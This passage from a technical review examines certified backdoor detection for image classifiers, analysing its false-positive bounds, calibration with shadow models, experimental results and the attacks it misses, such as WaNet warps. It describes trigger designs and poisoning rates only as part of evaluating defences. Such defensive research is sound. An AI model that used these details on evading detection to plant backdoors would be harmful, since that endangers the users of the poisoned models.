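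The defender discards a share m/N of the shadow models' scores, then sets the threshold so that a share α of the remaining scores lies above it. In total, a share m/N + α(1 − m/N) of all shadow scores then lies above the threshold. Training more shadow models narrows the gap between the mean false positive rate and its 95% point, but does not remove the increase caused by discarding scores. With 1,000 shadow models, the 95% point is 6.3% for m = 0 and 26.3% for m = 200.

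In return, the defender gets a larger certified region. Suppose the shadow scores were normally distributed with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.12, close to the values for ordinary clean models on SVHN. The 95th smallest of 100 scores would be about 0.64 and the 76th smallest about 0.53. For σ = 1 and a trigger robustness of 0.9, the largest trigger with a detection guarantee would grow from 0.93 to 1.20. The minimum trigger robustness needed for any guarantee would fall from 0.64 to 0.53.

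The highest certified true positive rates that Xiang and colleagues report on GTSRB, SVHN and CIFAR-10 all use m = 20 with 100 shadow models. The corresponding FPR guarantee has a mean of 24.8%, not 5%.

Xiang and colleagues discard the highest scores because they think these result from poor training, and they expect the better-trained models under inspection to rarely score so high. If they are right, the actual FPR may be far below the bound. But this doesn't tighten the theorem's bound, because dominance means only that clean models do not score higher than shadow models, and doesn't specify how much lower they score.

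Experiments by Bashari and colleagues show that discarding high scores unchecked can push the FPR above its target. Their calibration sets contained outliers, and they removed as many of the highest scores as there were outliers, but some of those scores belonged to ordinary samples. At a target of 1%, the FPR across six image datasets averaged 1.7% when outliers made up 1% of the calibration set, and 3.6% when they made up 5%. Their remedy is to have someone examine the highest-scoring samples and remove only confirmed outliers. This would not help CBD's defender, who trained every shadow model on clean data, because every score that CBD discards belongs to a clean model.

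It is also hard to choose m. Xiang and colleagues say that the choice may take prior knowledge, but they offer a rule for defenders who have little. The rule discards every score more than 1.645 standard deviations above the median, with the standard deviation estimated from the median absolute deviation. This removes 16% of the scores on GTSRB, 3% on SVHN, 1% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It would also remove about 5% of a normally distributed sample with no outliers. With 100 shadow models, discarding that 5% is enough to raise the mean bound from 5.9% to 9.9%.

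The theory also has a gap here, because the theorem assumes that m is fixed, but the rule sets m based on the scores. A defender can close the gap by setting a maximum for m in advance. Raising m never raises the threshold, so the bound for the maximum also covers every smaller m.

### Small calibration sets

The missing 1 matters most when there are few shadow models. With N = 10 and α = 0.05, the standard p-value is always at least 1/11, so the standard test never raises an alarm. CBD with m = 0 raises an alarm whenever a model scores higher than all ten shadow models. The bound on its FPR then has a mean of 9.1% and a 95th percentile of 25.9%.

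Xiang and colleagues also tested CBD with ten shadow models and m = 2, and found that it detected and certified about as many attacks as with 100 shadow models. With ten, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, and the bound on the false positive rate has a mean of 27.3% and a 95th percentile of 50.7%. For one calibration set in twenty, the theorem therefore does not rule out CBD flagging more than half of all clean models.

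To check the theorem, Xiang and colleagues trained 300 shadow models on GTSRB. They drew 25, 50 or 100 of them at random as a calibration set, measured the FPR on the rest, and repeated this 500 times for each calibration size and for m/N of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. They report that the Beta distribution dominated the observed rates in every case. The 95% point of the observed rates fell as the calibration set grew. For m = 0, the theorem's 95% points are 17.6%, 12.1% and 10.2% for calibration sets of 25, 50 and 100 models.

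This experiment is weak evidence about CBD in use. The calibration scores and the test scores came from the same 300 models, so the premise about dominance held by design. Since the FPR depends only on the ranking of the scores, any 300 distinct numbers would have given the same distribution of results. The experiment confirms the counting argument and the code but could not have revealed a problem with the premises.

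Larger calibration sets take more computing time. On a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, training and scoring one shadow model took 47 seconds for GTSRB, so 100 of them take a little under 80 minutes. One shadow model for TinyImageNet took about 42 minutes, so the 50 that Xiang and colleagues used would take roughly 35 hours. The defender can reuse the scores for other models with the same architecture and task.

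### When no false alarms occur

Someone who has clean models that played no part in the calibration can also bound the FPR by counting false alarms. If the FPR is p, then n independent clean models all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is below 5% whenever p is larger than

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the detector flags none of the n clean models, this value is an upper bound on the FPR with 95% confidence. It is roughly 3/n: 13.9% for 20 clean models, 5.8% for 50 and 1.0% for 300. For n = 10 it is 25.9%, the same as CBD's 95% point with ten shadow models. The two values match because in both cases ten clean scores lie at or below the threshold and none lies above it.

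Vovk finds that conformal guarantees are very similar to a more general version of this bound, which allows some errors among the n cases. He adds that several researchers have found the bound from held-out data surprisingly hard to improve on.

Counting false alarms on clean models can give a much tighter bound for CBD than Theorem 4.2 does. If a detector with m = 20 raises no alarm on 50 clean models, as happened on GTSRB, the false positive rate can be bounded at 5.8%, while the theorem's 95% point is 32.1%. Counting also requires no assumption about shadow models. However, it requires accurate clean models for the same task, which experimenters have but CBD's intended user does not.

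The bound also applies only to the calibration set used during the count. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains that the finite calibration set determines the true rate, and the finite test set then gives a noisy estimate of it. A defender who trains a new batch of shadow models gets a new threshold and a new FPR, which the old count no longer bounds.

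### How many alarms are true

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when backdoors are rarer. If only 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector with an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 98% raises on average 0.98 true alarms and 49.95 false ones per 1,000 models, so about 2% of alarms are true. A flagged model is still about 19 times as likely to have a backdoor as a randomly chosen one. If the FPR is 24.8% instead, only 0.4% of alarms are true.

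For half of the alarms to be true, the FPR would have to be about 0.1%. A standard conformal test at that level needs at least 999 shadow models, or it can never raise an alarm. On the same graphics card, that many models would take 13 hours for GTSRB and about 29 days for TinyImageNet.

An organisation that screens many models together can instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of clean models among those it flags. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all M models, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/M, and flags the k models with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with standard conformal p-values, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below α on average over calibration sets, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration set.

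Other ways of combining p-values fail because of that shared dependence. Fisher's combination test pools the p-values of a batch to decide whether it contains any outlier. Bates and colleagues calculate that the test's false positive rate is 20.5%, instead of the intended 5%, for large batches three times the size of the calibration set.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires very small p-values when backdoors are rare. Flagging a single model out of 1,000 at a false discovery rate of 5% requires a p-value of at most 0.00005, which is possible only with at least 19,999 shadow models. With 100 shadow models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so the procedure flags either no models or at least 199 of the 1,000.

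CBD's p-values can pass any cutoff because they can be zero. But if clean models score like shadow models, about ten of the 999 clean ones will score higher than all 100 shadow models and get a p-value of zero too. The procedure would then flag about eleven models, ten of them clean. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* calls this use of exact zeros in multiple testing the most worrying consequence of leaving out the 1.

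## How many attacks do the guarantees cover in experiments?

To find out how many attacks the guarantee covers, Xiang and colleagues planted several hundred backdoors and counted how many met the condition in Theorem 4.1. The share that did is the *certified true positive rate* (CTPR). The detector also detected every attack that met the condition, as the theorem guarantees.

### Small random triggers

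The main test used 50 attacks on each of four datasets. Each attack had a random target class and its own trigger of size at most 0.75. On GTSRB, the trigger brightened about a quarter of the pixels by up to 12 of the 255 brightness levels. On SVHN and TinyImageNet, it changed about half of the pixels in a 16 × 16 corner by up to 9 levels. The CIFAR-10 networks had trouble learning such patterns, so their trigger was a faint chessboard across the whole image, and only its strength was random.

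They added the trigger to some of the training images and relabelled these as the target class. They kept a model only if at least 90% of triggered inputs then got the target class and accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 2%. Otherwise they generated a new attack and trained again. They also trained 50 clean models per dataset to measure the FPR, and 100 shadow models (50 for TinyImageNet) to set the threshold. A second round used triggers of size 0.75 to 1.5. The best results, in per cent, were:

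| Dataset | CTPR, size up to 0.75 | TPR | FPR | CTPR, size 0.75–1.5 | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98 | 100 | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| SVHN | 84 | 100 | 0 | 76 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 98 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet | 40 | 72 | 10 | 28 | 84 |

The table gives the highest rates over a range of noise levels σ and three values of m/N (0, 0.1 and 0.2), the share of shadow scores that CBD discards. It therefore shows what CBD can do when the best settings are already known. A defender can't search for those settings this way without a supply of backdoored models. The rates may be only slightly lower without the search, because the rule that picks σ from shadow models gives values close to the ones that did well here.

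Doubling the size limit lowered CTPR on GTSRB by 30 points but did not reduce detections. The larger triggers still raised the score above the threshold, but the theorem no longer guaranteed that they would. TinyImageNet has the lowest coverage in both rounds, probably in part because it has 200 classes and one bad image in 200 is enough to lose the certificate.

With 50 attacks per dataset, the sampling error is large. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 71% to 93% for the 84% on SVHN, 26% to 55% for the 40% on TinyImageNet, and 3% to 22% for the 10% FPR on TinyImageNet (five false alarms). These intervals apply only to new triggers from the same random generator, so the 98% on GTSRB is not the probability that the guarantee covers the next real attack.

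It makes sense to leave out attacks that failed, but the filter on attack success also excludes dangerous ones, such as an attack that works 60% of the time on a stop sign. To get past the filter, Xiang and colleagues had to poison between 7.8% and 15.3% of the training images. These rates are high. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the most common rates were 1% and 5%.

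On CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates, down to 2.3%, with 100 attacks at each. More of the attacks failed, but CBD still detected the successful ones with high accuracy. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that two other detectors, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, were only 54% and 72% accurate when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. Their original papers had reported 95% and 100% at a rate of 5%. The lowest rate in any of CBD's tests was 0.4%.

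### Patches, chessboards and blended noise

The second set of experiments is closer to how a defender would use CBD. Xiang and colleagues trained the suspect models on the full training sets, chose σ with the shadow-model rule, and used three triggers from earlier work: a small BadNets-style patch of noise (2 × 2 pixels on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, 3 × 3 on SVHN), a faint chessboard pattern, and a noise image blended into the whole picture at 10% strength. They trained 20 models for each trigger on each dataset.

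They ran three uncertified detectors on the same models: Neural Cleanse, MNTD, and K-Arm, which like Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. The table gives the percentage of models that each detector flagged, with CBD's CTPR in brackets:

| Dataset and trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | MNTD | CBD, m = 0 | CBD, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, patch | 50 | 100 | 20 | 75 (5) | 90 (15) |
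| GTSRB, chessboard | 75 | 100 | 0 | 95 (80) | 95 (85) |
| GTSRB, blended | 20 | 100 | 0 | 80 (20) | 95 (35) |
| GTSRB, clean models | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN, patch | 80 | 100 | 10 | 75 (45) | 95 (65) |
| SVHN, chessboard | 100 | 70 | 10 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| SVHN, blended | 95 | 40 | 15 | 80 (75) | 90 (80) |
| SVHN, clean models | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 35 | 100 | 90 | 50 (5) | 75 (25) |
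| CIFAR-10, chessboard | 95 | 80 | 100 | 100 (90) | 100 (100) |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 60 | 55 | 75 | 45 (30) | 60 (40) |
| CIFAR-10, clean models | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

CBD detected 75–90% of the patch attacks on GTSRB but certified only 5–15% of them, or one to three models out of 20. It certified 80–100% of the chessboard attacks on every dataset.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the low CTPRs to trigger size. The chessboard changes each pixel value by at most 3 brightness levels on SVHN and CIFAR-10, so its size is at most 0.65. On GTSRB they used up to 6 levels, so its size is at most 1.30. A 2 × 2 patch typically has a size of at least 1.0 if its noise is uniform between black and white, and a larger size on a very dark or very bright background. Since the largest size counts, the 43 classes of GTSRB give the patch 43 chances to land on an unfavourable background. By the same calculation,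 the blended noise has a size of at least 1.6.

Size doesn't explain the results on SVHN, though. The patches there are larger, typically at least 1.5, and σ is only 0.39, about a third of its value on the other two datasets. The theorem should therefore cover fewer patch attacks on SVHN than elsewhere, yet CBD certified 45–65% of them.

The likely reason is how Xiang and colleagues estimate trigger robustness. They make 1,024 noisy copies of each triggered image and put the share that the model assigns to the target class directly into the condition. If every copy of every image gets the target class, the estimate is 1. Since Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, the condition then holds for a trigger of any size. If one copy of one image gets a different class, the estimate is 1,023/1,024, and with a threshold s* of 0.5 the largest trigger that the theorem covers on SVHN has size 1.21. That is smaller than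 a typical 3 × 3 patch or blended pattern, so many of the SVHN certificates for these two triggers probably depend on every copy getting the target class.

Even if an image scores 1,024 hits out of 1,024, we can be 95% confident only that its robustness is at least 0.997. Using that lower bound reduces the size limit to 1.08. Cohen and colleagues use such a bound when they certify predictions against adversarial examples. If CBD did the same, its CTPR for patches and blended noise on SVHN could be much lower. The theorem and the detection rates would not change.

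### False alarms on CIFAR-10

With no shadow scores discarded (m = 0), CBD flagged no clean models on any of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, discarding the ten highest of the 100 shadow scores raised the FPR to 20%, and discarding 20 raised it to 25%. Discarding scores also raised the TPR for patches from 50% to 75%.

The theoretical bounds, which average 14.9% and 24.8%, allow for such rates. But Xiang and colleagues expected clean models to score lower than shadow models, and the rates observed on CIFAR-10 are about what they would be if the two scored alike. On GTSRB and SVHN, clean models seem to score lower. All the rates for clean models are multiples of 5%, which suggests they were tested in groups of 20. If clean models scored like shadow models on GTSRB and SVHN, the chance of no false alarms among 20 models with m = 20 would be under 1%.

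Groups of 20 are too small to estimate the false positive rate (FPR) precisely. Five false alarms out of 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 49%.

### Is CBD a better detector?

Across the nine combinations of dataset and trigger, CBD detected an average of about 78% of the backdoored models with m = 0 and 89% with m = 20. K-Arm averaged 83%, Neural Cleanse 68% and MNTD 36%. These averages exclude WaNet, which CBD can't detect.

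The detectors' averages were measured at different FPRs. Neural Cleanse used its own outlier test and flagged 20–40% of clean models. K-Arm and MNTD have no built-in threshold, so Xiang and colleagues gave each the threshold that caught the most backdoored models at an FPR of 5% on each dataset. This gives both methods an advantage they wouldn't have in practice, because a real defender has no labelled models to tune on. CBD set its threshold using only shadow models.

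For a like-for-like comparison, they also tuned CBD's threshold in the same way. The tuned CBD detected 89% of the backdoored models at an FPR of 5%, against 83% for K-Arm, a difference of 12 models out of 180. The results varied by attack and dataset. K-Arm detected every patch attack on all three datasets, while the tuned CBD detected 65% of those on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the tuned CBD detected all the chessboard attacks and 90% of the blended ones, compared with 70% and 40% for K-Arm. CBD's score performs well compared with the uncertified methods, but a defender worried mainly about small patches would have done better with K-Arm in these tests.

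### Fewer shadow models and less data

Most of CBD's computing time goes to the shadow models. On one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, training and scoring one shadow model takes 49 seconds for SVHN and 38 seconds for CIFAR-10, so 100 take 1 to 1.5 hours. After that, scoring a suspect model takes under 10 seconds on the three smaller datasets and about 1.5 minutes on TinyImageNet.

Reducing the number of shadow models from 100 to ten, with m/N fixed at 0.2, did not change the chessboard results on any of the three datasets or the 25% FPR on CIFAR-10. The clearest loss was for patches on SVHN, where the TPR fell from 95% to 75% and the CTPR from 65% to 45%. Each drop is four models out of 20, so some of it may be chance.

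Cutting the training data to 100 images per class reduced CBD's performance more, in a test where Xiang and colleagues trained 100 shadow models. On CIFAR-10, the TPR for patches fell from 75% to 35%, and CBD no longer certified any patch attacks, because the badly trained shadow models raised the threshold. Results on GTSRB barely changed, but this is weak evidence that CBD needs little data, because the usual 5,000 clean images already average only about 116 for each of its 43 classes.

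Discarding 40% of the shadow scores recovered most of the lost detections. On CIFAR-10, the TPR for patches rose to 60% and the CTPR to 10%. The observed FPR was 5% there and zero on the other two datasets. But the guarantee becomes very weak. For N = 100 and m = 40, the bound on the FPR has a mean of 43.6% and a 95th percentile of about 52%. A defender with little clean data can therefore have a detector that seems to work, even though the proof doesn't rule out that it flags half of all clean models.

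### Independent tests

All of these numbers come from the group that designed CBD. Searches of the literature from 2024 to 2026 found no independent re-run, although one could appear in the tables of a paper on a different subject. Abad and colleagues cover CBD in their survey but do not test it. The "CBD" in their experiments is an unrelated method that works during training.

Later papers mostly compare their detectors with methods other than CBD. *Lie Detector* (2025) uses six detectors for comparison and the class subspace paper uses five baselines, but neither includes CBD. *RPP* contrasts its proof with CBD's, but RPP filters training data, whereas CBD inspects trained models.

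Repeating the main test on GTSRB, SVHN and CIFAR-10 would not be difficult, because Xiang and colleagues have published the code. The code does not cover TinyImageNet, where CBD did worst. Abad and colleagues independently tested 15 other defences on three datasets, using the defences' default settings. They found that methods which did well on handwritten digits often failed on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. CBD has no published results on images larger than 64 × 64 pixels, and it certified fewer than half of the attacks at that size.

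## Which assumptions do the guarantees rest on?

The certification algorithm of Xiang and colleagues takes the trigger and the target class as inputs to check the condition in Theorem 4.1. A defender has neither and learns only whether the detector raised an alarm.

### What the absence of an alarm proves

The defender can still learn something from a model that passes, by reading the theorem backwards: such a model contains no attack in the certified region. In symbols, for every class t and every way of changing the K images that the defender used,

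π ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s*) + Δ/σ).

When σ = 1.14 and s* = 0.5, if no alarm goes off, then for every change of size up to 0.75, at least one of the K images has a robustness of at most 0.745. The limit rises to 0.906 for changes of size 1.5. For a 2 × 2 patch that turns from black to white, it is 0.9988, which rules out almost nothing.

These limits concern robustness to CBD's very heavy noise, so a model that passes can still contain a backdoor that works perfectly in everyday use.

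The result also applies only to the K images the defender happened to pick. Suppose a trigger is robust enough on 95% of the images in each class and fails on the rest. The guarantee then covers the attack only if all K images come from the 95%. The chance of this is 60% with ten classes, 11% with 43 classes and about 1 in 28,000 with 200 classes.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

The proof of Theorem 4.1 requires only a small change to each of the K images that leads to the same class and survives noise. It doesn't require that someone planted the backdoor, so the detector must also flag a clean model that happens to have such a weakness.

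Clean models have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet and found 315 such weaknesses, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single class. A planted patch they show for comparison covered 4.6%. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 weaknesses.

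Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme. Models learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit these shortcuts in the same way as planted triggers. They conclude that this makes it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one.

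An alarm caused by a natural weakness is useful to a user deciding whether to deploy a model, because an attacker could exploit the weakness whether or not someone planted it, but it is a false alarm for a user who wants to accuse the supplier of sabotage. CBD's false positive rate (FPR) counts every alarm on a clean model, so it includes these alarms as false positives. If the premises of Theorem 4.2 hold, the theorem therefore also implies that the share of clean models with a natural weakness in the certified region is at most the FPR.

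Many natural weaknesses probably lie outside the region. The ImageNet patch changes about 22 × 22 pixels, or 1,452 color values. Even if each value changes by only a tenth of the brightness range, the patch has an L2 norm of 3.8.

### Probabilities estimated from 1,024 draws

Theorem 4.1 uses the exact robustness π, but the certification algorithm replaces it with the raw share of hits among 1,024 noisy copies. This estimate can equal 1, in which case the algorithm certifies a trigger of any size, as the SVHN results suggested.

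The true value can't be 1 for a working classifier. A network that classifies a clean image correctly with some margin also classifies a small neighbourhood around it correctly. Gaussian noise added to any input has a tiny but nonzero probability of landing in that neighbourhood. Cohen and colleagues make the same point when they note that a class can have probability 1 under Gaussian noise only if the classifier chooses it almost everywhere.

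The error can be large well before π gets close to 1. Suppose one image has a robustness of 0.999 and the others are so close to 1 that their copies always reach the target class. All 1,024 copies of the first image then reach the target class in 36% of runs, and the algorithm returns an unlimited region, although with s* = 0.5 the theorem covers triggers only up to 3.09σ.

A lower confidence bound fixes this. If an image's true robustness is p, then n independent copies all reach the target class with probability pⁿ, which is below α whenever p is below α^(1/n). After n hits out of n, the defender's analyst can therefore use α^(1/n) in place of 1, with confidence 1 − α. For 1,024 draws and 99.9% confidence, this bound is 0.001^(1/1024), or about 0.993. When some copies miss, the analyst can use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound.

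The bound needs no correction for the number of images. If the analyst computes it for each image and takes the lowest value, that value is too high only if the bound for the least robust image is too high, which happens at most 0.1% of the time.

More draws help slowly. With s* = 0.5 and a hit on every draw, the largest trigger that the repaired algorithm can certify is:

| Draws per image | Lower bound on robustness | Largest trigger |
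|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.9933 | 2.47σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

At the published running times, 100,000 draws per image would take about 6.5 minutes per attack on SVHN and 2.3 hours on TinyImageNet. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives a method for reducing the number of draws. It can stop sampling as soon as there is enough data to decide whether a point is robust at one given radius, without weakening the statistical guarantee. CBD's certification is a yes-or-no decision of this kind, so the method should apply to it too.

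The model's score is an estimate too, so an attack just inside the certified region can miss the threshold by chance. With ten classes, the score is estimated from 10,240 draws, and adding 0.018 to s* in the condition keeps this risk below 0.1%. When s* = 0.5, this shrinks the certified size by only about 0.05σ. The FPR bound needs no such margin as long as CBD scores shadow models and inspected models with the same number of draws, because the calibration scores then contain the same kind of error.

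### Do shadow models score higher than clean ones?

Theorem 4.2 assumes that the scores of shadow models stochastically dominate those of the clean models the defender will inspect. Xiang and colleagues plotted both groups' scores for all four datasets and reported that the shadow models clearly scored higher on each.

The plots support the premise, but the samples are too small to test it closely. The main certification experiment used 100 shadow models and 50 clean ones on most datasets. At those sizes, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, rejects dominance at the 5% level only if the share of clean models above some threshold exceeds the share of shadow models by about 21 percentage points. The FPR depends on the top few per cent of scores, where each group has only a handful of models. Dominance allows the two groups to score alike near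 the top, as they seem to on CIFAR-10, but that leaves no safety margin.

The paper's only test of clean models with unusual training data is the class-imbalance test on SVHN, which found no rise in the average score. Imbalance was worth testing because MM-BD, an earlier detector that Xiang co-designed, raises false alarms on imbalanced data. But the test compares averages, while false alarms come from the highest scores, and with 20 models per group, the top 5% is a single model.

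Xiang and colleagues also offer a proof for a simplified case with two equally common classes, a and b. It starts from the best possible classifier, which picks the class under which the image is more likely. Suppose more of the noisy copies fall into class b than into a, so that b determines the score. If the decision boundary moves so that the classifier requires stronger evidence for a, more noisy copies of images from both classes fall into b. The expected score therefore rises, and it keeps rising as the boundary moves further. If poor training moves the boundary this way, poorly trained models score higher.

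This proof does not fully establish the premise. It covers only expected scores, whereas dominance has to hold at every threshold. It also covers only two classes, and only boundary shifts that favour the class already in the lead. Even with two classes, a small training error can move the boundary the other way. If that reduces b's share of the noisy copies from 55% to 52%, the score falls from 0.55 to 0.52.

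More training data may not reliably lower the score, for a further reason. Cohen and colleagues observe that at fairly high noise levels, noisy images hardly overlap with natural ones. An ordinarily trained network never sees noisy images in training, so there is no particular reason to expect it to classify them correctly. How it classifies them may depend as much on its architecture, its starting weights and how its developer altered the training images as on the amount of data. A clean network gets a high score if it happens to classify most very noisy images as "frog".

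Some evidence supports what Xiang and colleagues expect. On CIFAR-10, cutting the defender's data raised the shadow models' scores, at least among models trained in the same way.

### Models trained in a different way

In all of these comparisons, the shadow models had the same architecture and training settings as the models under inspection. A real defender knows a downloaded model's architecture but may not know how its developer trained it. The developer may have started from a network trained on other data, used different image alterations, or compressed the result. Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, but also to architecture and training procedure. The FPR stays under control when the shadow models share the suspect model's weaknesses, because those weaknesses also raise the threshold. Weaknesses found only in the suspect model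 can raise its score without raising the threshold, so a clean model may be flagged as backdoored.

A modest difference between shadow models and clean models can raise the FPR a lot. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and the threshold cuts off the top 5% of shadow models. If clean models score half a standard deviation higher on average, the FPR is 12.6%, and if they score a full standard deviation higher, it is 26%. With 20 of 100 shadow scores discarded, the threshold cuts off the top 24%, and the same shifts raise the FPR to 42% and 62%.

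Without an accurate clean model, the defender can't check this directly. They can train a group of shadow models with each of several plausible recipes and set the threshold using the group with the highest scores. This covers only the recipes they thought of, and a higher threshold makes the certified region smaller.

If dominance fails, the detection guarantee still holds, because Theorem 4.1 holds for a given s* regardless of how that value was obtained. The detector would still be guaranteed to catch the attacks in the certified region, but there would be no guaranteed bound on how many clean models it flags.

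### One target class

Theorem 4.1 uses the number of noisy copies, from all K images, that fall into one class t. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) also tested their attack in an "all-to-all" form, which sends images of class 1 to class 2, images of class 2 to class 3, and so on. It succeeded on 93.4% of triggered images in CIFAR-10 and 98.3% in GTSRB.

CBD's score can't detect a pattern in which noise moves images from each class to the next at the same rate, because the score uses an average over images. Suppose there are four classes with one clean image each, and noisy copies of each image keep their class with probability 0.6 and move to the next class (from the fourth to the first) with probability 0.4. Each class then receives 0.6 from one image and 0.4 from another, so every entry of the average is 0.25. This gives the lowest possible score, even though noise changes every image's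 class 40% of the time.

A backdoor meant for images of a single class, like the yellow square on stop signs, has a similar effect. It shifts the model's predictions towards the target class on only one of the K images, so it can add at most 1/K to the average. For GTSRB, which has 43 classes, this limit is 0.023.

The theorem still holds when a model contains several triggers, and the alarm must go off if any one of them meets the condition. But the model assigns each noisy image to only one class, which limits how robust triggers with different target classes can be. At σ = 1.14, if a trigger of size 0.75 has a robustness of 0.9, the model must assign at least 73% of noisy copies of clean images to its target class. Two such triggers with different targets would need 146% of the copies, so a model can't contain both. At most one of two triggers of this size with different targets can have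 a robustness above 0.745. If neither does, neither is guaranteed to be detected at a threshold of 0.5 or more.

### WaNet and the reply to it

WaNet's trigger is a slight warp of the whole image, and the same warp changes different pixels in different images. With a single target class, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% on GTSRB. Other, random warps did not activate the backdoor, and the networks still classified 93.6% and 98.0% of those images correctly, respectively.

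Xiang and colleagues concede that CBD neither detects nor certifies WaNet, which they attribute to WaNet's low robustness to noise. They argue that such attacks hardly survive environmental noise or simple preprocessing. To show this, they trained 20 WaNet models on each of GTSRB and SVHN and classified every input by majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies. At small noise levels, the attack success rate fell quickly with no clear loss of accuracy on clean images.

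The reply's claim about environmental noise holds for a defence that adds Gaussian noise, but not for everyday conditions. In the WaNet paper, Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The attack still worked on 96% of the triggered images, and the model classified 98% of the clean ones correctly. Even allowing for the small sample, the attack's success rate under these conditions was probably above 86%. This doesn't contradict the result for the vote, which uses independent noise in every pixel, because a camera mostly adds blur, colour shifts and reflections.

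A defence based on voting also has to run on every input for as long as the model is in use. The running time is bearable, since Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture with 100 noisy copies. However, a user who relies on this defence is altering how the model works instead of inspecting it once.

The noise levels don't match either. The vote preserves accuracy only when the noise is light. CBD's σ is so large that shadow models give the right class an average probability below 10%, so a vote at that level would be useless. A trigger could therefore survive light noise but fail under heavy noise, in which case it would win the vote and the detection guarantee would not cover it. The experiment tested WaNet as published, and the CBD paper reports no test against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

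WaNet's warp may also be too large for the certified region. If a warp changes the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by a root mean square of 0.05, its size is 2.8. At σ = 1.14 and s* = 0.5, the warp would then need a robustness above 0.992 to fall inside the region.

Xiang and colleagues expect people or simpler detectors to catch triggers that are too large for the guarantee. Nguyen and Tran explained five attacks to 40 volunteers and asked them to tell triggered traffic signs from genuine ones. The volunteers misjudged 38.6% of the WaNet images, against 8.7% for patches and under 3% for the three other triggers. The detector Neural Cleanse also missed WaNet on all four datasets in their paper.

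### Could two kinds of certificate cover every attack?

Certified detection and certified training can also miss some attacks even when used together, because their proofs measure strength differently. For CBD, a strong attack has a small trigger that withstands noise, while for certified training, a weak attack makes few or small changes to the training data. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, for example, an attacker who poisons a few samples can influence only some of the networks. An attack with many poisoned samples and a large trigger can lie outside both guarantees.

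The voting defence offers a version of the idea that needs no control over training. Suppose the defender runs CBD and the vote at the same noise level σ. A trigger is sure to win the vote on an image if more than half of the noisy copies reach the target class. Setting π = 0.5 in Theorem 4.1 shows that CBD must detect every such trigger smaller than

−σΦ⁻¹(s*).

Below this size, a trigger that wins more than half of the votes on all K images sets off the alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover other triggers below this size, which can still win on some images, or with less than half of the votes if the rest are split among many classes.

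The limit is positive only if s* is below 0.5, and it is small when the noise is light enough for ordinary models. With σ = 0.1 and s* = 0.15, the limit is about 0.10. A trigger of that size could change about 700 of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level each. Heavier noise tends to raise s*, and once s* passes 0.5, a trigger with a robustness between 0.5 and s* wins the vote but has no detection guarantee at any size.

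A model trained on noisy images could tolerate a larger σ, and the user could check this by testing it on clean images with added noise. The shadow models would need the same training. With σ = 0.5 and the same threshold, the limit would rise to about 0.52, which is still smaller than many of the triggers in CBD's main test. Training with more noise would also lower accuracy. The ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained this way were right on 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

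## Can poisoned samples be detected with guarantees?

A defender who inspects a training set or incoming inputs has an advantage over CBD's user, because some of those samples may carry the trigger if there is one. Three published methods use this advantage and come with theorems. One screens the inputs to a deployed model, one screens the images in a training set, and one compares a suspect dataset with a clean one. All three use conformal prediction to limit false alarms, but their theorems differ a lot in what they guarantee about detection.

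### Screening inputs to a deployed model

In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Xian, Wang and colleagues run a hypothesis test on each incoming input. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from the clean distribution, and the alternative is only that it doesn't, because the defender doesn't know the backdoor distribution. They acknowledge that nobody can prove anything about the true positive rate (TPR) without some assumption about triggered inputs.

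The defender has the finished model, can read the activations in its last hidden layer, and has n clean samples (1,000 by default). Xian and colleagues' procedure is unrelated to Xiang and colleagues' model detector, though both are abbreviated CBD.

Their bound on the FPR works with any score for which higher values are more suspicious, as long as the clean scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The defender sets the alarm threshold so that the share of clean scores at or below it is

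1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

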